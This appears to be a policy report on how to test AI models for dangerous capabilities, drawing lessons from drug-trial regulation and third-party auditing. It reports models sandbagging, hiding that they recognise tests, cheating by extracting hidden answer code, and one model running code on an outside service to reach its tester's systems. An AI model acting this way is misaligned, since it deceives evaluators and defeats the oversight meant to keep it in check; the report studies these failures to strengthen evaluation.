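Outsiders who cannot train a model can still learn a good deal from its failed attempts. In 2024, METR published guidelines that sort failures into three categories. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model may have refused on ethical grounds, or a fault in the scaffold may have cut off half the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. In a trade-off, the fix would help with some tasks but might harm others. A model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but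 telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

When a spurious failure occurs in the graded test, testers should fix the fault and either rerun the task or continue from that point, or else count the attempt as a success. They should try to overcome real failures beforehand, on a separate development set, and count any that remain in the graded test as failures. They can treat a trade-off as either kind. In the hospital test, if the model failed ten tasks because it refused and twenty-two because it misunderstood the network, the ten refusals should not count as evidence of safety.

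The categories are useful to outsiders because many spurious failures are easy to recognise. The model tends to repeat them, and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task can usually spot and correct them. Under METR's procedure, the testers write a short explanation of every failed attempt. A reviewer can compare each explanation with the transcript to check that no spurious failure counted against the model. If a failure also appeared in the development set, the reviewer can check whether the testers tried to fix it, or at least dealt with the five most important causes of failure.

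Some warning signs appear only when a reviewer looks at many results together. If the model fails even the easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If it scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten in six attempts at the same task, the task may have several interpretations, or the scaffold may sometimes crash. If the score falls after testers exclude or repeat some attempts, the testers may be manipulating the result. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a model with a known hidden ability, as a positive control.

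METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". A reviewer can confirm that the testers correctly handled the failures they saw, but can't tell whether a prompt nobody tried would have worked. If testers label a failure as a real inability because they don't know the fix, the transcript may look the same as it would if no fix existed.

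Reading transcripts is also a weak defence against sandbagging. In the auditing game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Real models do not always mention that they have noticed a test. IAPS reports that in AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often but disclosed this more often. Apollo Research (2026) expects models to get better at concealing this awareness as they become more capable.

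#### Two METR evaluations

In November 2025, METR used many of these checks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The first estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then reviewed many failed attempts by hand and found seven tasks with problems, such as requiring tools that the model did not have. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this correction was biased upwards because it had looked for faults only in tasks that the model failed.

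METR also looked for signs of under-elicitation. The model could use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but gained little after the first 5 million. With OpenAI's Codex, the model's time horizon seemed to be under an hour, much shorter than with METR's scaffold. METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks, but the result is some evidence that OpenAI was not already selling a much better setup that METR had missed.

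To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An automated monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers decided all seven were false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR thought serious sandbagging was unlikely, partly because the model was too unreliable to deceive people consistently, but had no good way to rule it out.

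OpenAI also assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it had shared any elicitation methods or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. These assurances bear directly on whether OpenAI had held back effort, but METR assumed they were true and did not verify them.

In the transcripts from METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

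| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out, so counting the attempt as a failure can hide an ability. In a hacking test, the cheating might itself be the dangerous skill. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a setup mistake had made impossible. The model failed, but while cheating it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

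### The size of the safety margin

The right safety margin depends on how much of a model's ability the testers may have missed. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can score at least 0.50, and the model being tested could score 0.60 with the best elicitation. If the testers elicit only 80% of that performance, they will record a score of 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 and pass a dangerous model.

If the dangerous score is 0.50 and a reviewer can vouch only that testers recovered at least 80% of the performance a model could attain, action has to start at 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, because a model that scores 0.40 might be able to reach 0.50. The model that scored 0.48 would no longer pass. In general, action should start at *r* × *d*, where *d* is the dangerous score and *r* is the share of attainable performance that testers can be trusted to recover.

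| Recovery the reviewer can vouch for | Score at which action starts |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.475 |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.30 |

A lower line causes more false alarms. For example, if a harmless model could reach at most 0.45 and the testers happened to recover 90% of that, it would score about 0.41 and trigger safeguards it didn't need.

Regulators can use this to change the developer's incentives. Weak elicitation helps the developer when the line is fixed at 0.50, but it also lowers the line if the line depends on how much recovery a reviewer can vouch for. A developer that helped outsiders raise that figure from 60% to 95% would move the line from 0.30 to 0.475. The developer would then have a reason to share what it knows, provided the reviewer demanded evidence of the recovery rather than taking the developer's word for it.

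That evidence is hard to find because nobody knows the highest score the model could reach. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 78% of its estimate after removing the faulty tasks, close to the 80% in this example, but more work might have raised the estimate again. A second team can try to beat the first team's score. Testers can also measure how much they recover from a model whose hidden abilities they already know, though those may be easier to recover than the abilities of a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

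A margin also can't make up for very bad elicitation. On the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored only about 7% as high with Meta's prompt as it later did in a single attempt with Naptime. If the dangerous score were 0.50, the threshold for action would have had to be 0.035, which almost any model that solved a task would have reached.

### Whether elicitation can give an upper bound

The safety-margin calculation assumes that someone can put a limit on how much the testers missed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot provide this limit. A model that breaks into the simulated hospital can do at least that, so success gives a lower bound on its ability. If it fails, better tools or more training might still let it succeed, and no principled method can show that testers have found the most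 it can do. A model that is partly competent at each step of an attack might even learn the rest while carrying it out.

As in their earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators only have to outdo human attackers. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs. It is harder to be sure whether they can outdo a hostile government, whose skills are secret, and their advantage largely disappears if someone steals the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations do not yet meet even this lower standard.

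Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more hopeful. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on capability, but only for particular models in a particular setting. When the danger is people misusing a model, the argument for the bound depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. Developers would have to repeat the tests as prompts and scaffolds improve, since an old result would not cover new methods.

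A model's capabilities are harder to set an upper limit on if it might perform differently after release. Redwood Research suggests a developer could argue that the model isn't sandbagging, for instance because its scores follow the trend of earlier models. If a model sandbags on many tasks, training it to be more useful may remove the sandbagging. If it sandbags on only a few, its scores may show a suspicious pattern. This argument works best where testers can predict the scores, but such predictions can go badly wrong, as when the blue team in the auditing game suspected an honest model.

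Alternatively, the developer could argue that training has removed any sandbagging. This requires that the model also sandbags on the training tasks, that the training rewards better performance, and that the improvement carries over to the graded tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, split equally between training and testing. If the model sandbags only on one of the five test tasks, the training may never affect that sandbagging. Similarly, training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking.

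Human demonstrations may also be poor guides to what a model can do. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that used its own methods. Barnett and Thiergart similarly object that nobody could write a demonstration of a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered, even if a model could find it.

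Both sides accept that evaluators could bound what human attackers can do, if the evaluators are more skilled and the weights are secure. They disagree more about models that act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart think the limits are fundamental, while Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" that experiments on deliberately weakened models can help answer. Redwood concedes that such experiments can only show whether testers recover abilities that someone already knows how to bring out. Taylor and colleagues knew that training had restored Cedar's full performance because the red team could unlock that performance for comparison. Testers have no such comparison for a new model, so any upper bound on what it can do on its own remains an assumption.

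### The access outsiders need

If outsiders can only send prompts to the finished model, a low score mainly shows how far one team got. That may be enough to assess the threat from amateurs who will have the same access, if the team has more skill, time and money than they do. To conclude anything more, outsiders also need to be able to train the model. The auditing game suggests that they should fine-tune even a helpful-only version on demonstrations of each kind of task that matters, then check whether the score stays low.

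Outsiders need the model's full reasoning and the transcripts of all attempts, including those the developer excluded. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But outsiders also need to know how the developer trained the model, because training that punishes suspicious thoughts may teach it to hide them. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

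To find out whether the developer held back effort, outsiders need its records of the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuned versions it tried, with their scores. If the records show that the model scored 0.55 with six hours per task, and the developer submitted a test with a one-hour limit, a reviewer can ask for an explanation. Without the records, the reviewer has only an assurance like the one METR received from OpenAI.

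Outsiders also need enough time. The blue team missed Oak partly because it ran out of time. During the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR on November 12 that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

A developer may have good reasons to refuse some of this access, such as protecting the model's weights. In their paper on assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review the developer's argument that its elicitation was adequate, and that development stop if the argument fails. Under that rule, a developer that denied outsiders fine-tuning access or enough time would find it harder to use a low score as evidence of safety.

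## What drug trials show about sponsors who help choose the test

Drug regulators can examine a company's plan for a trial before the trial begins, when a weak test can still be fixed. The company, which regulators call the sponsor, usually pays for the trial of its own drug and gains a great deal if the drug succeeds. It also helps choose the endpoint, which is the outcome fixed in advance that decides whether the trial has succeeded.

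### How a company and the FDA agree on an endpoint

Companies test a drug on fairly small groups of patients in phases 1 and 2, before the large phase 3 trials that regulators usually rely on for approval. After phase 2, a sponsor can meet with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to discuss its planned trial. If it wants a firmer commitment, it can request a Special Protocol Assessment, which may lead to a written agreement on the trial's design and size.

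Under the FDA's guidance, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the sponsor proposes the trial design by submitting a full protocol with a statistical plan, evidence for its choices and specific questions for the FDA. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days but may take longer if it needs advice from outside experts. If the sponsor sends a revised protocol before the FDA replies, the 45 days start again. A trial that has already started recruiting patients doesn't qualify.

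Suppose a company has a drug for heart failure and proposes a six-month trial that counts hospital admissions. The FDA might reply that the trial should also count deaths and last two years. The company can revise the protocol or ask for a meeting. It can also run the trial its own way, because the law does not require an agreement, but it then risks spending years on a trial that the FDA finds inadequate.

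An agreement covers the critical parts of the design, such as which patients can take part, the doses, the endpoints and the planned analyses. It does not mean the FDA has approved every detail or will approve the drug if the trial goes well. But once the trial begins, the FDA can change the agreement only with the sponsor's written consent, or if the director of the reviewing division finds a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. For example, new data might cast doubt on the endpoint, or the sponsor might have left out relevant facts. The FDA must explain its reasons and offer the sponsor a meeting. If the sponsor changes the endpoint on its own, the agreement no longer binds the FDA.

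Between 1997 and 2016, the FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements and, by the FDA's count, withdrew less than 1% of them.

### Vascepa

One of the exceptions was an agreement with Amarin, the maker of Vascepa, which lowers triglycerides, a kind of fat in the blood. The FDA approved Vascepa for people with very high triglycerides. Amarin also wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people on statins whose levels were high but less extreme, and agreed with the FDA on a trial called ANCHOR. The endpoint was a change in triglycerides, and in 2011 Amarin announced that the drug had met it.

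In October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement, even though the trial had answered the agreed question. According to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013), the agency no longer thought that lowering triglycerides was enough to show that a drug reduced the risk of heart disease in these patients.

Amarin appealed. It also complained that the FDA had asked its outside advisers the wrong question, and thought they would have favoured approval if they had voted on the use the agreement covered. In January 2014 the FDA division refused to reinstate the agreement, and Amarin's shares fell 24% in a day, as BioCentury reported in *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014). According to Amarin (2014), the division still thought the evidence justified a trial of whether Vascepa reduced major cardiovascular events.

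Amarin had reason to complain, since it had spent years on a trial whose endpoint the FDA had accepted. But a proxy can be a poor one even when both sides have agreed to it. The 0.60 threshold on OpenAI's protein test could also turn out to be a poor proxy, even if OpenAI had negotiated it with a regulator and never changed it. A regulator needs a way out of a bad agreement, and the FDA's rule limits abuse of that power by requiring a scientific reason that emerged after the trial began.

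### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an independent committee had found they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then looked at the data again and thought they might show a benefit. In June the FDA agreed to analyse the data jointly with Biogen, and two years later it approved the drug under the name Aduhelm.

Staff of two US House committees investigated the approval for 18 months. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), they counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. The true number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a full record. At least 66 calls and email exchanges had no official record beyond the messages that scheduled them. One FDA reviewer said that Biogen kept the joint working group's records and emailed them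 to the agency.

The FDA's own statisticians were among the sceptics, and one concluded in September 2019 that the evidence of effectiveness was not substantial enough. The working group stopped inviting the statisticians around October, after they raised concerns about the analyses.

In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers to review the drug. Normally the company and the agency each write their own briefing for such a panel. This time they wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could therefore see the agency's responses in advance, and FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph written by the agency to the company's section. The statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. None of the 11 advisers recommended approval.

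The FDA had been considering aducanumab under its ordinary standard, which required evidence that the drug helped patients. After an internal expert council responded unfavourably on April 7, 2021, the agency turned to accelerated approval, which can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It told Biogen of the change on April 28. In June it approved aducanumab because the drug reduced amyloid plaque, a build-up of protein in the brain. The outside advisers had never considered accelerated approval. Biogen had until August 2029 to complete a trial testing whether patients benefited.

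The FDA defended its decision to ABC News, saying it had based the approval on a scientific evaluation of the data, Good Morning America reported. The agency's internal review found that working closely with Biogen was appropriate, given how many people needed a treatment, but that the joint briefing was not, when the agency's own reviewers disagreed. Accelerated approval was also an option at the first meeting in June 2019, but the House committees' staff found no sign that anyone seriously considered it then.

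In both cases, the FDA changed the endpoint it relied on after it had the trial results. With Vascepa, its reason concerned triglycerides in general and would have applied equally if Amarin's trial had failed. With aducanumab, the agency adopted the easier endpoint after the drug's results on the harder one had failed to convince its experts. A public record and a fixed endpoint are supposed to prevent that sequence, though it doesn't prove that the FDA favoured Biogen. The sceptical statisticians, who were in the best position to object, also had little part in the joint work.

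### Whether an adviser should also be a judge

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also advises companies on how to design trials. It gave such advice on about two thirds of the medicines that companies later submitted to it for approval. In *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (July 2019), European Ombudsman Emily O'Reilly considered whether the people who advise a company on a medicine should later evaluate it.

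EMA's own employees already kept advising companies separate from evaluating their medicines, but some of the scientific experts on its committees did both. Two experts called coordinators lead the preparation of the advice, and two called rapporteurs lead the evaluation when the company applies for approval. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had also been a coordinator for the same medicine. In one case each year, both rapporteurs had.

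EMA argued that experts are scarce in some fields, so a ban could harm patients by excluding the best ones. Its advice is not binding, and whole committees make the final decisions. National regulators and drug companies mostly agreed, adding that using the same expert would be more consistent. Many academics and civil society groups replied that experts who have recommended a trial design may feel committed to it, and may fear for their reputations if they later find it inadequate.

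EMA also reported that 15% of companies that followed its advice failed to get approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. The advice may have improved the trials, but companies that follow advice may also be more careful in other ways, and evaluators may go easier on a design their colleagues recommended. The figures don't show which of these explains the difference.

O'Reilly found no case in which an expert had been biased. She was concerned that people who have given specific advice are naturally reluctant to change their minds, and that committees start their discussions from the rapporteurs' drafts. She suggested that EMA separate the roles as far as possible and ensure that at least one of the two rapporteurs had not been prominent in advising the company. If EMA had to use the same expert for both, it should publish the reason. She also wanted a detailed log of the advice, including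 the experts' names.

EMA agreed to most of this. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019), the agency will keep the two groups of experts apart "to the greatest extent possible", log its advice, and publish it once the medicine is on sale. In its response, EMA defended early advice as a way to get better studies and accepted that the later assessment must be independent.

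### What happened when trials had to name their endpoint

Even a well-chosen endpoint offers little protection if researchers can replace it after seeing the data. They could measure ten outcomes and report only the best, much as an AI developer could run four protocols and keep only the lowest score. Registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers record the trial's main outcome, called the primary outcome, on a public site such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and readers can compare that record with the published paper.

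*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

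Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If researchers had been free to present those outcomes as the main result, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome.

This result doesn't show that registration caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin point out that the sample was small and that much else changed around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment adds any benefit. The government institute also became more involved in running the trials. Also, 12 of the 25 later trials had begun before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so their researchers can't have registered them before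 starting. For those trials, registration at most limited what researchers could change between the start of the trial and its publication.

Registering a trial's outcomes in advance also does not ensure that the paper reports them correctly. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and accepted any change that the paper disclosed. Of 67 trials, 58 had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 undisclosed new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial.

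The figure of 58 may overstate the problem, because it includes trials that only left out or added a minor outcome. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in their primary outcomes was 31%. Eight of those studies also examined how the discrepancies affected the results, and found that they favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

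Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every one. All five had endorsed the reporting standard that the papers broke. Comparing the papers with the record revealed the switches, but nobody with the power to demand a correction had been doing it.

#### Sponsorship

Most evidence on sponsors compares the results of studies they pay for with the results of other studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions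 matched their own results less often.

The usual checks for bias did not explain the difference. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias these checks can't detect. It could come from decisions made before the trial, such as which drug to compare with and at what dose. A more innocent possibility is that companies pay for large trials only when they expect the drug to work. Kaplan and Irvin suggest a similar reason why industry trials might succeed more often than government ones.

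More recent figures fit this pattern but don't distinguish between the explanations either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. When industry paid the full cost, 92% of the trials favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% when others shared the cost. Since these were among the most cited trials, the sample probably contains a higher share of successes than trials in general.

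### When a careless trial helps the sponsor

Drug companies usually want their trials to find an effect, while an AI developer gains when an evaluation finds no dangerous capabilities. This difference seriously weakens the analogy. A good drug may look useless in a sloppy trial, where patients skip pills and nurses record the wrong numbers, so the company has a strong reason to run the trial well. A sloppy evaluation may instead help an AI developer by making a dangerous model look safe.

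The closest evidence on sponsors who would prefer to find nothing concerns side effects. Cochrane found only four papers that compared how often industry-sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on harms. Sponsored studies did so 1.37 times as often, but the margin of error ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might have been much more reassuring than other studies or somewhat less. There is therefore very little evidence on the incentive that AI developers have, and the best statistics on sponsorship bias concern sponsors who hope to find an effect.

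Carelessness does help the sponsor in some drug trials. In a non-inferiority trial, the sponsor compares a new drug with an established one and tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. Suppose the established painkiller reduces pain by 10 points more than a placebo, the margin is 4 points, and the new drug has no effect. In a well-run trial, the new drug comes out 10 points worse and fails. But if many patients skip doses or take other painkillers, the established drug may be only 2 points better than a placebo. The new drug then looks only 2 points worse, which is within the margin, so it passes if the trial is large enough.

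The second trial lacked assay sensitivity, the term that ICH E10, an international guideline published by the FDA, uses for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference between two drugs shows that a trial had this ability, but if it finds none, the drugs may be equally good or the trial may have been unable to tell them apart.

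Under the guideline, sponsors can support a non-inferiority trial with evidence that earlier trials of similar design regularly detected the established drug's effect. The new trial must use similar patients, treatments and endpoints and be run to a high standard. The margin can't be larger than the smallest effect the established drug reliably has, since otherwise a drug with no effect could pass. If the historical evidence doesn't exist, sponsors should not use a non-inferiority trial to try to prove effectiveness.

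They can also include a positive control, a case with a known effect that the test should detect. In the painkiller trial, the company could give a third group of patients a placebo, which would make the established drug the positive control. If that drug beat the placebo by the usual 10 points, this would show that the trial could detect a working painkiller. A difference of only 2 points would make the result for the new drug unreliable.

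Non-inferiority trials often succeed. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, an analysis of 120 very large trials, reports that 15 of the 17 with non-inferiority designs reached non-inferiority, while only 33 of the 120 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 15 successes may reflect treatments that really were similar, because researchers tend to run such trials when they already expect similarity. But sloppiness can also produce a finding of non-inferiority, and it is hard to distinguish the two explanations from the result alone.

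The guideline also covers safety trials in which the sponsor hopes to find no difference between the drug and a placebo. In these cases, it is critical to know whether the trial "could have shown such a difference if there had been one". Every low score on a dangerous capability evaluation likewise raises the question of whether the evaluation could have detected the capability if the model had it.

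### A positive control for an AI test

METR has suggested one positive control for AI tests, a model known to have a hidden ability. The wider comparison with assay sensitivity is an inference from drug trials and is not established practice in AI testing.

Suppose a new model solves 8 of the 40 tasks in the hospital test. An older model solved 22 of them in an earlier evaluation that gave it six hours per task and a file for its notes. The testers then rerun the older model in the new model's set-up. If it solves only 5, the set-up has hidden most of its ability, and the new model's low score is not reassuring. If it solves 21, the set-up can detect that much ability, at least in that model.

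The control should normally score close to the threshold. If safeguards are required once a model solves 20 tasks, a control that normally solves 38 could lose a third of its performance and still score above 20, so the testers might not notice the problem. A control that normally solves 22 would fall to about 15, below the threshold. Drug researchers have a similar problem when they choose a very powerful treatment as a control, because even a poor trial might detect its effect.

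Different controls would catch different faults.

| Positive control | What a failure would reveal | What a success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A known solution to each task | Tasks that are impossible in the test environment | Whether the model had good prompts and enough time |
| A different model that is known to be capable | A poor scaffold, a short time limit or broken tools | Whether the new model needs a different scaffold |
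| A copy of the new model with a deliberately hidden ability | Elicitation that can't recover hidden skills | Whether a model that sandbags for its own reasons is harder to elicit |

A developer could pass the second control with a set-up that suits the old model and not the new one. In Starace's experiment, for example, the best scaffold for Claude models was not the best for others. ICH E10 warns of comparable tricks in drug trials, such as giving one drug at too low a dose or choosing patients who have already failed to respond to it. A small token budget resembles a low dose. An outsider should therefore choose, or at least approve, the controls.

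Blinding would help too. According to the guideline, people who know which treatment a patient received may treat the patient differently or make different decisions about which results to exclude. Testers who know which model is the control may likewise work harder to fix its failures. If testers can't be blinded while running the test, a separate reviewer who doesn't know which model made each attempt could at least decide which failures were spurious and which tasks were faulty.

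For the most worrying abilities, there may be no capable model to use as a control. The first model that could break into a well-defended hospital, for example, would have no predecessor that had done so. Human experts could show that the tasks are possible with the same tools, but not that the testers know how to get the best out of the new model. Drug researchers face the same limit when no treatment has reliably worked in earlier trials, and the guideline's advice is to use another design. For AI, this suggests that testers without a suitable control should not treat a low score as proof that the model lacks the ability.

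Even a good control can't fully solve sandbagging. Unlike a pill, a model might detect that it is being tested and then behave differently from the control in ways unrelated to how well the testers did their work.

### Which safeguards carry over

The part of the FDA's procedure that best suits AI tests is its division of labour, in which the sponsor proposes and the regulator approves. The developer of the hospital model could propose the tasks, the time limits and the scaffold, because it knows the model, and an outside body could demand changes before the test. The outside body would need evidence for these choices, as the FDA does, and enough expertise to notice what the developer had left out.

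If leading companies release a model about every two months, a 45-day review would take up most of the time between releases. This problem is probably manageable, because an outside body could approve one protocol for a series of models and then review only the changes.

A bigger difficulty is that AI developers can run a test privately before they propose it. A phase 3 trial takes years and costs too much for a company to run it several times in private and register the most flattering version. But an AI developer might run the forty hospital tasks in an afternoon, change them and run them again. Registration would then have little effect, because the developer would already know the result. To prevent this, the outside body could approve the protocol before the model has finished training, or require a record of every earlier run.

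The public record also has to change. A drug company can publish its endpoint without spoiling the trial, but an evaluator can't publish questions about biological weapons, and a model may train on any public tasks. The developer could give the full protocol to an outside body in advance and publish only the threshold, the scoring rules and the number of attempts. EMA's log, which becomes public only after approval, is a precedent for delaying publication. The COMPare results suggest that someone should also be responsible for comparing the final report with the original protocol, and have the power to require a correction.

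The separation of advisers from judges would need few changes to work in AI testing. An evaluator who has spent weeks helping a developer design a test shouldn't be the only person who decides whether the test was good enough. AI testing, like EMA, has a shortage of experts, so complete separation may be impossible for now. O'Reilly's fallback, that at least one of the two lead assessors should be new to the case, requires only one more person. The aducanumab case also suggests that outsiders who work closely with a developer should keep their own record of the contacts, and that colleagues who disagree should be able to put their objections in the final report.

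Some features of drug regulation would do harm if AI regulators copied them exactly. A Special Protocol Assessment protects the sponsor from a regulator that changes its mind, which is fair when a trial takes years. But if someone discovers a much better scaffold a week after the protocol is agreed, evaluators should be free to use it, because attackers will be free to use it too. The protocol should fix the tasks, the scoring and the threshold, and set a minimum for elicitation instead of a maximum. Evaluators would also need a way to replace a threshold, for reasons unrelated to the model's score, if it turned out to be wrong, as the FDA did with Vascepa's endpoint.

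Drug regulators also have an advantage that a better protocol can't supply, because a company has to show that a new drug works before selling it. If a trial is too poor to show anything, the drug normally stays off the market. An AI developer that runs an equally poor test can often release its model, because the test found no danger. Requiring a wider safety margin whenever elicitation is in doubt would give the developer a similar reason to want a sensitive test.

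## Whether evaluators chosen and paid by developers are independent

An outside evaluator may know how to run a sensitive test and still have reasons to go easy on the developer. Suppose the developer of the hospital model brings in a red team to attack it as an adversary would. The developer may choose the team, pay it, control its access to the model, edit its report and later offer its members jobs.

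A developer's choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose three firms would test the model in good faith but, because their methods differ, would find that it solves 16, 21 and 24 of the forty tasks. If safeguards are required at a score of 20 and the developer can guess which firm will record the lowest score, it can hire that firm and avoid the safeguards.

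When developers choose and pay their evaluators, evaluation firms have a reason to give lower dangerous capability scores than their competitors. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge packages of loans, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to packages full of risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

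An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it accepts no funding from the leading AI companies. But METR can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives it access. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". This is a politician's account of private conversations, so we can't tell how often such caution changes a report.

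A developer that controls the report can hide bad results without influencing the test. The red team could find a serious flaw, and the public might learn only that a test took place. A subtler problem is that a tester who hopes to work for the developer in the future has a reason to please it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required its more polluting plants to have a private firm audit them every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, which reported its pollution readings to the state regulator. A plant gains when its auditor finds little pollution, so comparing these plants with AI developers avoids the main weakness of the drug trial comparison.

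*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants and received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plants could not reward or punish them. Independent engineers also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

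The engineers also back-checked plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more accurately where the new rules applied, so the rules changed how auditors behaved and did not simply replace bad auditors with good ones. Emissions at plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary), mainly because the dirtiest plants made cuts.

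Because each plant got all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A reform that only moved payment to a central pool might have achieved much less.

In Gujarat, the state required the audits, so auditors did not need a plant's goodwill to get in. AI evaluators paid from a central pool would still have a reason to please a developer if they needed its permission to test a model.

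The other difference is that an engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney a week later with standard equipment. A second AI team could rerun the hospital test under the same protocol to check whether the first had reported its score honestly. But if the second team got a higher score with a better scaffold, that would not prove the first had been lenient. Back-checks would therefore catch false reporting much more easily than weak elicitation.

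### Guards and attackers from the same company

American nuclear power plants test their guards with mock attacks, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, oversees and judges. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply a permanent team of attackers. Wackenhut already guarded about half of the plants. At those plants, the attackers would be testing their own employer's work, and Wackenhut could lose a contract if they won convincingly.

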